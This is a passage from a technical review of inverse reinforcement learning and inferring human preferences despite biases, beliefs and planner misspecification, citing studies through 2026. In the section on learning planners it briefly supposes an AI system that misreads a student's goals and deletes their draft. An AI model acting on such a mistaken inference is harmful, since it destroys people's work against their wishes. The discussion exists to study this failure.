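So far, the person in the example has watched television every evening. Suppose they now watch it on 73 per cent of evenings and exercise on the others. Suppose also that they are Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the better action more reliably. If d is again the reward for television minus the reward for exercise, then

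P(television) / P(exercise) = exp(βd), so βd = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

We can learn only this product from observing the same choice on more evenings. The person could have β = 1 and d = 1, or they could choose more carefully, with β = 4, between options that differ by only a quarter of a point. They could also have β = −1 and d = −1, preferring exercise but tending to pick whichever option they like less. Changing the sign of β turns the planner into its negative, so a class that allows both signs fails the negation test. If we assume that β is positive, we can infer that the person prefers television, and if we also know the value of β, we can infer by how much.

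We learn more when there is a third option. Suppose the person chooses television 66.5 per cent of the time, reading 24.5 per cent and exercise 9 per cent. The log-odds of television over reading are 1, and so are the log-odds of reading over exercise. For any positive β, reading is therefore halfway in value between the other two. A flawless maximiser would have watched television every night, and we would know only that reading and exercise rank below it. The extra information comes from the model's assumption about how much less often people make serious mistakes than minor ones.

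The Boltzmann formula has several justifications. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, people always pick the best option, but each option's reward includes a random amount that only they can see, perhaps because a good film is on or their knee hurts. If these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent instead gets a bonus for varying its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models have the same equations and that no record of states and actions can distinguish them. For a single choice, one could also read the formula as describing mistakes.

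Anyone who wants to help the person needs to know which reading is right, but the behaviour and the estimate of d are the same under both. With β at 1, a reward of 0 for exercise and a reward of 1 for television, an assistant that books television every night raises the person's average reward from 0.73 to 1 if the evenings of exercise are mistakes. If they are good responses to private circumstances, the same bookings lower the average from 1.31 to 1, because the person can no longer exercise on the nights when exercise is better.

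### Choices that affect the future

Most decisions also change what happens next, and the standard model for such decisions is soft optimality. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A soft-optimal agent makes Boltzmann choices among actions using these values, which account for the randomness of its later choices. We assume that β = 1 and that we know γ and the dynamics (the probabilities that each action leads to each state).

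Under these assumptions, two reward functions R and R′ produce the same behaviour exactly when they are related by potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ can assign any number to each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* states that shaping never changes the behaviour and that every other change to the reward does. Shaping has no effect because the added terms cancel. The amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted one step later, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state, and the agent's choices cannot affect that.

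Two reward functions related by shaping can still describe quite different people. Suppose exercising tonight makes a person fit tomorrow, watching television leaves them unfit tomorrow, and γ = 0.9. Ann gets a reward of 1 every evening she is fit and nothing from exercise itself. Ben doesn't care about fitness but gets 0.9 from exercising. Both get the same reward from television. If we set Φ to 1 for being fit and 0 for being unfit, the formula turns Ann's rewards into Ben's, so they exercise equally often. But if a drug kept everyone fit whatever they did, Ann would have no reason to exercise, while Ben would keep exercising.

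One member of every such family is the logarithm of the policy itself, R′(s, a) = log π(a | s). This closely resembles the reward in the degenerate greedy pair, since it implies that the person wants to act as they do. With the planner fixed, however, it can be used to compare policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the difference in total reward between any two policies is the same under every member of the family. An assistant could therefore use the logarithm of Ann's policy to rank every plan for her evenings correctly without learning whether she likes exercise or fitness, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

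To find the reward itself, economists usually add a normalisation. The most common one assumes that we already know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. For example, they might assume that a customer who leaves a shop without buying anything gets zero reward. Shaping leaves exactly one number per state undetermined, and the anchor supplies it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this assumption is far from harmless. Suppose Ann and Ben get nothing from television itself. Ben's reward for a television evening is then 0 in both states, but Ann's is 1 when she is fit. An observer who anchors television at zero therefore concludes that Ann enjoys exercise for its own sake. The observer's model fits her behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that she will keep exercising when she takes the drug.

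Some normalisations use real information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the observer fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, so a hospital could set that average from recorded outcomes under standard care. This information comes from measuring outcomes, and the observer could not have inferred it from the doctors' choices.

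The alternative is to watch the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward up to a constant. Watching Ann with and without the drug would be enough to tell her from Ben. Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The learner tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. However, it works because the planner is fixed in advance, as in Amin and Singh's experiments on optimal agents.

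### Adding specific biases

Boltzmann choice and soft optimality allow for random errors but not habitual ones. If someone smokes every day but wants to quit, we would conclude under either model that they want to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) therefore builds two common failings into the planner, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

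Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay of D days has a present value of A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with an agent who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The agent takes the $100 now if

100 > 110 / (1 + k), which requires k > 0.1.

The agent prefers the later $110 in the distant pair if

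110 / (1 + 31k) > 100 / (1 + 30k), which simplifies to 10 + 200k > 0.

The second condition holds for every positive k, so any k above 0.1 fits both choices. No constant daily discount factor fits both, because taking the $100 now requires a factor below 100/110, or about 0.91, and waiting for the later $110 requires a factor above that.

These two choices do not prove that the agent is inconsistent, though. Suppose a tenant has rent to pay today, so a dollar today is worth 1 to them and a dollar on any later day is worth 0.8. They take $100 today because the later $110 is worth only 88 to them. When both payments are in the future, the $100 is worth 80 and the $110 is still worth 88, so they choose to wait. Their reward depends on the date, but they have no bias. Asking again on day 30 would help, because the hyperbolic discounter now switches to the immediate $100, while the tenant sticks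 with the $110. But if the tenant switches too, we could still suppose that another bill has arrived.

Economists have proved that this ambiguity arises more generally. In a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting, people multiply rewards one, two and three periods away by qγ, qγ² and qγ³, where a q below 1 represents a bias toward the present. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study people who know they have this bias. They prove that for any values of q and γ, some set of date-dependent rewards reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. This set is unique if the reward of one option is fixed at zero. The choices alone therefore cannot show whether the person is biased.

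To estimate q and γ, the observer must rule out some of those rewards. For instance, we might assume that a race next month changes what tonight's exercise leads to but not how pleasant the exercise is. Any change in behaviour then shows how heavily the person weighs the future. Abbring and colleagues show that two such restrictions leave only a finite number of possible pairs of q and γ, and usually identify them. In their simulations, however, only the product qγ could be estimated precisely. A product of 0.72 could describe someone who is patient but easily tempted (q = 0.8, γ = 0.9) or someone who is less tempted but cares less about the distant future (q = 0.9, γ = 0.8).

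Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs of present bias, such as preference reversals and a willingness to limit one's own future choices. If our television watcher pays in advance for an exercise class and agrees to a fine for missing it, that is hard to explain by a love of television alone.

Evans and colleagues instead put a joint prior on an agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience k, level of random noise and type. One type does not discount. A "Naive" agent discounts hyperbolically but expects its later selves to share its present priorities, while a "Sophisticated" agent predicts its own lapses. They then use Bayes' rule to infer from a sequence of actions how probable each combination of these properties is. The noise parameter ranges only from random choice to perfect maximisation, so the prior excludes agents that minimise their utility.

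The test case is a small map with places to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This is a poor plan whatever she wants, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. In the model, her behaviour fits either a high level of noise or a Naive agent who values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them at close range. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a Sophisticated agent would. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

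The model's results can contradict a simple count of choices. In three episodes, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency indicated that the agent preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible. In another, 71 people without that evidence wrote their own explanations. Most of these fitted the model's categories, and the three most popular kinds also scored highest in the model. False beliefs and plain preferences were more popular than temptation. Finally, 50 people judged the three episodes, and 54 per cent (±7 points) thought the agent preferred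 the café.

These results are good evidence that people do not just count choices. The last one is weaker than it looks, because its margin of error includes an even split. The experiments also measure agreement with human judges, whose answers can't be checked because the agents on the map have no real preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. Their figure of 0.59 also depends on the prior, and rises if we assume that high levels of noise are less likely. Widening the planner class has replaced a confident and probably wrong answer with a cautious one that depends on our prior assumptions about people.

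### What the person believes

The noodle shop is one case of a general problem. People act on their beliefs about the dynamics, which may be wrong, so these beliefs are a third unknown alongside rewards and the discount factor. In the fitness example, with two states and two actions, behaviour gives us two probabilities, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about whether each action in each state leads to fitness, and one discount factor.

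Beliefs and rewards are almost perfectly interchangeable as explanations of behaviour. Suppose television is worth 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Carl values a fit evening at 1 but thinks exercise raises his chance of being fit tomorrow by only 0.3. Dora values a fit evening at 0.3 and is sure that exercise works. Both expect a future reward of 0.27 from exercise, so they behave identically and lean towards television. If exercise does work, Carl would benefit from knowing this. His expected reward from exercise would rise to 0.9, and he would start to favour it. Dora already knows, and an assistant that pressed her to exercise would be working against what she wants.

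Rawat and Rust review the restrictions that economists use to separate beliefs from rewards. The usual one is rational expectations, which assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer can then estimate those beliefs from what happens after each action. In this example, the assumption is correct for Dora but wrong for Carl. Rawat and Rust point out that newer "model-free" methods, which learn directly from recorded transitions without modeling beliefs, also implicitly assume that the person expected the transitions that occurred.

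If we already know the reward, we can solve for the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. We can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, we can then infer from the choice of serves how the players think each direction affects their chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. This method works for tennis because the scoring makes the reward clear, but in most of life the reward is what we are trying to find.

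Some models of decision-making can make goals partly identifiable. In rational-inattention models, people choose how much effort to put into learning about their options. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers a version with no hidden differences between people. In this version, one part of the utility is identifiable even if people's prior beliefs are wrong and the observer does not know them. Another part is only partly identifiable unless the observer knows those beliefs. If the observer can somehow establish all of the utilities, they can then work out the beliefs.

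Even if we know an agent's reward and have a good record of its beliefs, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and recovery. We then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the system has seen. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of these new patients and the second in 80 per cent. In the other, the rates are 80 and 40 per cent. We know the system's goal is for patients to recover, but we cannot tell which treatment it will choose. In other cases the observed data rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues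 derive the exact conditions under which this happens.

Some predictions are reliable even though the reward is not identified. Suppose somebody pays Ann and Ben for each workout, and we know what the payment is worth to them. Adding the same amount to both reward functions leaves them related by shaping, so we predict the same response whichever one we believe. Removing an option, such as television on Sundays, also leaves them related by shaping. The two predictions differ only when a change alters the consequences of actions, as the fitness drug does. Rawat and Rust cite several results of this kind, which matter in practice because many policy questions concern prices and permitted options. But all of these results assume the planner is known, and most also assume the beliefs are known.

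### When the assumed model is wrong

Nobody thinks people are exactly Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person may depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. The observer assumes the person plans according to f, but the person actually plans according to g. If the person's reward is R, the observer sees the behavior g(R) and looks for a reward R* such that f(R*) = g(R). The mistake about the planner is harmless if R* is equivalent to R for the purpose at hand.

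Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R and R* are equivalent. The weaker requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove the following results for known dynamics and a known discount factor.

| Assumed model | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | Only if the model is exactly right and the person uses every optimal action | Not guaranteed, even if the model is right |
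| The person is Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though β may differ from the assumed value |
| The person is soft-optimal | No simple description | Only if the person is soft-optimal, though the weight on variety may differ |

The Boltzmann model is the better choice of the first two because it allows for random mistakes across a wide range of carelessness. But it still requires the best action in each state to be the most frequent one, so it fails for people whose usual choice is a mistake, such as a lazy person who would rather exercise but watches television on 73 per cent of evenings.

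The stronger standard rules out even departures from the assumed model that look harmless. Suppose a person chooses television over exercise and coffee over tea, each 73 per cent of the time. They think carefully about their evenings (β = 2) and hardly at all about drinks (β = 0.5), so the true differences in reward are 0.5 for the evening and 2 for the drink. An observer who assumes a single β concludes that the two choices matter equally. The observer correctly identifies the preferred option in both cases, but an assistant relying on this conclusion would have no reason to favour the coffee if it could secure only one, even though the coffee matters four times as much.

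The discount factor and the dynamics also have to be right. Skalse and Abate prove that, for almost any model, if either is wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to give even the right optimal policies. Suppose a person has γ = 0.9 and values a fit evening and an evening of television at 1 each. After discounting, exercise is worth 0.9 to them, so they lean slightly towards television. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 and fixes a fit evening at 1 must put television at 0.6 to explain the same slight lean. An assistant that used these rewards with the person's real discount factor would recommend exercise, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. Restricting the reward functions, for example to simple combinations of a few features, does not usually help.

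These theorems require exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow for small errors and find that very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The Boltzmann formula shows one way this could happen. If a person watches television on 99.9 per cent of evenings, βd is about 6.9. At 99.99 per cent it is about 9.2. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate by 2.3, more than twice the entire estimate for the person who watches on 73 per cent of evenings.

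Villin and colleagues give a more encouraging bound. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for example because the observer has the wrong β, the learned policy's additional loss is at most proportional to the expert's own suboptimality. The two findings are compatible because Villin and colleagues measure how well the learned policy performs, and a badly wrong reward can still lead to good actions. Their bound is most useful for people who are already close to optimal, such as skilled drivers. It guarantees little for the lazy person, whose shortfall is large and is what we want to discover.

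In a single environment, a bad model of how someone makes decisions can still fit their behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action some chance is soft-optimal for some reward function. The lazy person's behavior therefore fits the model perfectly, and the method returns a well-defined reward that is not theirs.

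Predicting behavior in new circumstances is a better test, and models of this kind have sometimes passed it. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Such success is evidence against many wrong combinations of planner, beliefs and reward, but not against the negated pair, which makes the same predictions in every environment, or against any other planner that matches the assumed one in every case we observe.

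### How wide should the class be?

Researchers can reduce misspecification by adding planners to the class, as Evans and colleagues did, but each addition may make more rewards consistent with the behaviour. For the person who watches television on 73 per cent of evenings, if the planner has a bonus b for television, as in the lazy planner, the behaviour now implies that β(d + b) ≈ 1, or d ≈ 1/β − b.

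| Planners in the class | Feasible values of d |
|---|---|
| β = 1, no bonus | 1 |
| β from 1 to 4, no bonus | 0.25 to 1 |
| Any positive β, no bonus | anything above 0 |
| β from 1 to 4, bonus up to 0.2 | 0.05 to 1 |
| β from 1 to 4, bonus up to 0.5 | −0.25 to 1 |
| Any positive or negative β, no bonus | anything but 0 |

Now suppose that the truth is d = −0.2, with β = 4 and a bonus of 0.45. The person mildly prefers exercise but usually watches television out of laziness. With any of the first four classes in the table, we would wrongly conclude that the person prefers television. The class with a bonus of up to 0.5 contains the true planner, but with it we can no longer infer which activity the person prefers. The class in the last row allows d = −0.2, but only if we assume the person tends to choose whatever they like less, which would give bad predictions about how they would respond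 to other temptations.

We can still infer which option a person prefers when we allow a range of biases, as long as none of them is large enough to outweigh the difference in reward that the behaviour suggests. Allowing a laziness bonus of up to 0.2 makes the estimate less precise, but we would still conclude that the person prefers television. An observer can therefore act on the result if they are sure the bonus is at most 0.2, but not if they think it could be as high as 0.5.

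Assigning probabilities to the planners does not remove the difficulty. If β is fixed at 4, every bonus between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely, and the prior on d is flat, then the probability that the person prefers television is one half, and it stays at one half after a million evenings. Changing it would take evidence about the size of the bonus, which could come from laboratory studies of laziness, or from situations like the tennis match, where we already know what people want and can measure how far they fall short. The observer would then have to assume that people are about as lazy at home as in those situations.

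## Learning the planner from data under weak assumptions

An observer who doesn't know how lazy a person is, or even whether laziness is the right bias to look for, could try to learn the person's whole planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person turns goals into actions, then used the network to infer the person's goals.

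Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Any list of biases will probably leave some out, so Shah and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need one.

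### The same planner in every task

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner without assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. The planner now takes an environment description w as well as a reward function R, and the same planner must explain the person's behaviour in every task.

This assumption makes the indifferent planner less plausible. Suppose a person walks through the same maze twice and heads for different exits because they want different things. A planner that ignores rewards returns the same route both times, so it cannot explain both walks. But if every maze is different, the planner could memorise a route for each. Shah and colleagues discourage this by penalising large weights in the network, which favours simpler planners.

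However, the assumption does not determine the sign of the reward. If a planner works the same way in every task, its negative does too, so the class still fails the negation test no matter how many tasks we add.

Shah and colleagues therefore need a further assumption. They try assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that we already know what the person wants in some of the tasks. Under the second assumption, if we know that someone wants to leave a maze and we see them walk to the exit, we can tell they are not a minimiser. This only helps with other tasks if the person plans the same way in them. Shah and colleagues admit this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

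### How the two methods work

Both methods use a value iteration network. Value iteration, a standard way to plan a route on a grid, gives each square a value equal to the square's reward plus the discounted value the agent can expect from its best next move, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The network runs ten rounds of a similar calculation but learns some of the numbers in it from data, such as how likely a move is to succeed, so it can represent someone who misjudges the risk of slipping.

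The network is also differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted behaviour. Training can therefore adjust the weights, the rewards or both to match the observed policies.

When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. Take 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network's weights until it reproduces the person's policies.
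2. Take 1,000 tasks with unknown rewards. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the policies in these tasks.

When no rewards are known, the method relies on near-optimality and has three steps:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on 7,000 random tasks and train the network to imitate it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the person's 8,000 policies.
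3. Adjust the weights and rewards together, starting from these values, to improve the match.

The second method uses the assumption of near-optimality only to set the starting point for training. The last step scores the network on how well it matches the person's behaviour, so a planner that minimises negated rewards would score as well as one that maximises the true rewards. But training makes many small changes and tends to settle on a good match near where it began. Shah and colleagues rely on this tendency to keep the planner close to optimal.

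### Results on simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on simulated demonstrators because they needed to know the true rewards. Each task was a 14 by 14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. Two of the biased ones were the Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters that Evans and colleagues had modelled. The other three were a myopic demonstrator that saw only nearby rewards, an overconfident one that underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one that overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions from a Boltzmann distribution.

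Shah and colleagues gave every method 8,000 demonstrations and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They scored each method by planning optimally with its inferred rewards and measuring the true reward this plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the demonstrator. The last row of the table replaces the network with an exact planning calculation.

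| Method | All twelve demonstrators | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from the near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |
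| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect choices | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions, but most of their advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy demonstrators. Without noise, assuming optimality did as well as learning, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator often reaches the best square eventually, so an observer who assumes optimality can identify that square and collect most of the reward by going there and staying.

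The myopic demonstrator is a harder case because it may settle for a small reward nearby and miss a larger one further away. Without noise, assuming that this demonstrator was optimal scored 82.8 per cent, slightly more than learning from the near-optimal start (82.6) or from known rewards (81.0).

The best evidence that learning can correct a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Learning from known rewards scored 98.5 per cent on the Naive version and 98.8 on the Sophisticated one, about 20 points more than assuming Boltzmann rationality. For these demonstrators, the gain depended on knowing some of the rewards, since learning from the near-optimal start scored only 75.8 and 77.0, roughly the same as the Boltzmann assumption.

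### How much the near-optimal start contributes

Learning the planner and rewards together scored 86.4 per cent with the near-optimal start and 2.6 per cent without it. Both cases used the same network, demonstrations and training objective. Shah and colleagues could therefore learn almost nothing about the demonstrators' goals from a shared planner and 8,000 demonstrations until they also assumed that the demonstrators were roughly pursuing those goals.

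The failure did not show up in the network's predictions. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and asked each method to predict what the demonstrator would do. For the optimal demonstrator, the network trained without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, and the one trained with it predicted 63.6 per cent. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent, although its inferred rewards were the best. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good, but a researcher who used it to choose a method would have chosen the one whose rewards were useless.

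A reversed sign does not fully explain the 2.6 per cent. If the method had inferred the exact opposite of the true rewards, planning with them would have led to the worst squares and a score well below zero. More likely, the network encoded rewards in a way that its own planner could use but an ordinary optimal planner could not. The near-optimal start would then both select the right sign and ensure that a higher number meant a better square.

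Stopping the second method before its last step is the same as assuming optimality, and scores 67.0 per cent. The last step, which trains the planner and rewards together, raises the score to 86.4 per cent. Almost all of the increase comes from the noisy demonstrators.

The method never specifies how close to optimal the person must be. The closeness it assumes depends on how far training moves the weights, which is hard to translate into a claim about a person. Kim and colleagues are clearer about their assumption because they set an upper bound on how far each imperfect demonstrator falls short of optimal, but a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

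Kim and colleagues also prove that a group of demonstrators can reveal the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if none of them comes close to following it. For this to work, the demonstrators' behaviour has to be varied enough, and some of the bounds on how far they fall short of that policy have to be nearly exact.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead assume that people become near-optimal over time. When there is only one state, their method finds the best action by assigning all the reward to the learner's last action. This amounts to copying the learner, which works under the assumption that the learner eventually does well. It would not help with someone who repeats the same mistake for years, such as staying on the sofa every evening.

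### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues were disappointed by their results because the network was a poor substitute for exact planning, and they concluded that the resulting loss was much larger than the benefit of learning about biases. When the demonstrator was optimal, the rewards inferred with the exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for learning from known rewards and 88.5 per cent for learning from the near-optimal start. (The paper's main text gives 86.2 for the near-optimal start, but its full results list that figure under a variant that trains the planner and rewards in turn.)

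Yet the exact planner averaged only 71.9 per cent across all twelve demonstrators, well below both learning methods. It calculates the best route exactly but assumes that the demonstrator makes almost no random mistakes. It scored between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent on the six demonstrators without noise, but only 8.7 per cent on the noisy version of the optimal one. Using the network therefore lowered the score by about ten points when the assumption about the demonstrator was right, while a wrong assumption could lower it by ninety. Which loss matters more depends on how well we already understand the person. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what we know about human biases.

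The loss from approximate planning turned out to be avoidable when some rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behaviours and known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. They reran the 2019 grid experiments 30 times, and their method scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. It matched or beat learning a planner from known rewards in every condition. They suspect it does better because it doesn't have to approximate a planner and then work backwards through it.

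### Calibrating on tasks with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues also show how much an observer can learn from known rewards without assuming that the demonstrator is near-optimal. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target. In the deliberately misleading demonstrations, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the target. On a scale where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the target, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, against 0.96 for policies trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored below zero. In another task, the demonstrator only pointed towards where an object should go, and the method learned that the object should be picked up and moved there.

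A demonstrator who always goes to the wrong side is a problem if we have only their behaviour. If we also know their rewards, we can learn which way they err and correct for it. Similarly, if we knew that a person had wanted to exercise on a hundred evenings when they watched television, we would not take the next evening of television as evidence that they preferred television.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, and some technical conditions hold, their method converges with enough data to the average reward given the observed behaviour. If different goals lead to the same behaviour, that average depends on how common each goal was in the training data.

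Suppose 100 people watch television every evening, and we know that 60 of them prefer it to exercise by 1 while 40 prefer exercise by 0.2. The method would estimate a preference for television of 0.52 for anyone who behaves this way. If 10 preferred television and 90 preferred exercise by the same amounts, the estimate would be −0.08 and an assistant would recommend exercise. Both estimates are correct averages for their groups, but we can't infer from either what a particular person wants. A researcher who applied the first estimate to a population like the second would give most people the wrong advice.

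Some biases are hard to measure even when the rewards are known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. A driver attends to an object if this improves the plan enough to justify the effort, but may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with known goals and tried to infer these habits from 125 trips by each.

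Banerjee and colleagues could more easily identify a simulated driver's tendency to ignore traffic cones than its tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a car carried ten times the penalty, and the danger of a collision made the driver attend to parked cars anyway, which hid the bias. Calibration may therefore miss a bias if the known tasks give people strong reasons to overcome it, and the bias could reappear when those reasons are weaker. The researchers also applied the method to real traffic scenes, but again with simulated drivers.

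### Inferring planning limits and goals together

In most everyday situations we know neither the person's goals nor their limitations. A more modest approach than learning an arbitrary planner is to assume that people plan sensibly but only so far ahead, and to infer how far. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a general framework for such choices, in which the researcher fixes some features of the planner, infers others, and describes the behaviour in terms of the features chosen. The inferred planning depth therefore depends on what the researcher has fixed, including the form the reward can take.

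For example, a person who walks to the end of a corridor may plan far ahead and want only the reward of 1 on the last square. Or they may look just one square ahead and find each square a little better than the one before, with rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on the last three. Both explanations predict the same walk. But if somebody blocks the corridor just before the last square, a person who plans far ahead has no reason to set out, while one who looks one square ahead still walks up to the barrier.

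*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) looks for evidence of limited planning in how choices change as planning gets harder. It describes an agent that usually prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when finding a route to the orange one takes more searching. If rewards depend only on which star the agent reaches, these choices fit an agent with a limited search budget but not an optimal planner. Without that restriction on rewards, they could also fit an optimal planner that dislikes complicated routes.

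Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. Their model assumed the same search procedure that had generated the behaviour, and it recovered the agents' search budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of actions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, and they attribute its remaining mistakes to errors in the inferred rewards. Among human chess players, they found larger budgets for stronger players and in slower games. But they assumed that every player wanted to win, so the human data tested their estimates of planning and not of goals.

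Comparing people who want the same thing can also help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider several experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. They prove that if an observer assumes the wrong rates, there may be no reward function that explains the experts' behaviour, or exactly one, up to a constant, which can still be wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a narrow range of discount rates was compatible with any reward function. Each additional expert adds one unknown rate but a whole policy to explain, so wrong guesses become easier to detect. The observer doesn't need to know the discount rates in advance, but the experts must still want the same thing and plan well at their own rates.

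*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to infer both rewards and planning depth from real people. It used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its model has several planners that look different distances ahead but share one reward function, and it learns which planners to rely on in each situation. The model predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the driving task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

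This is good evidence that the new planners describe people better, but weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are closer to what people want. A network that imitated the participants without inferring any rewards predicted more of their actions than either method in both tasks. The new model's rewards also correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the driving task. Retraining the new model on the same data produced rewards that correlated with its original ones at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planner altered the rewards only slightly more than retraining did.

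The estimates of planning depth were less stable in the driving task. Estimates of how much each driver's planning depth changed when they were behind another car agreed only weakly between training runs on the same data.

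## Requiring the planner to resemble human cognition

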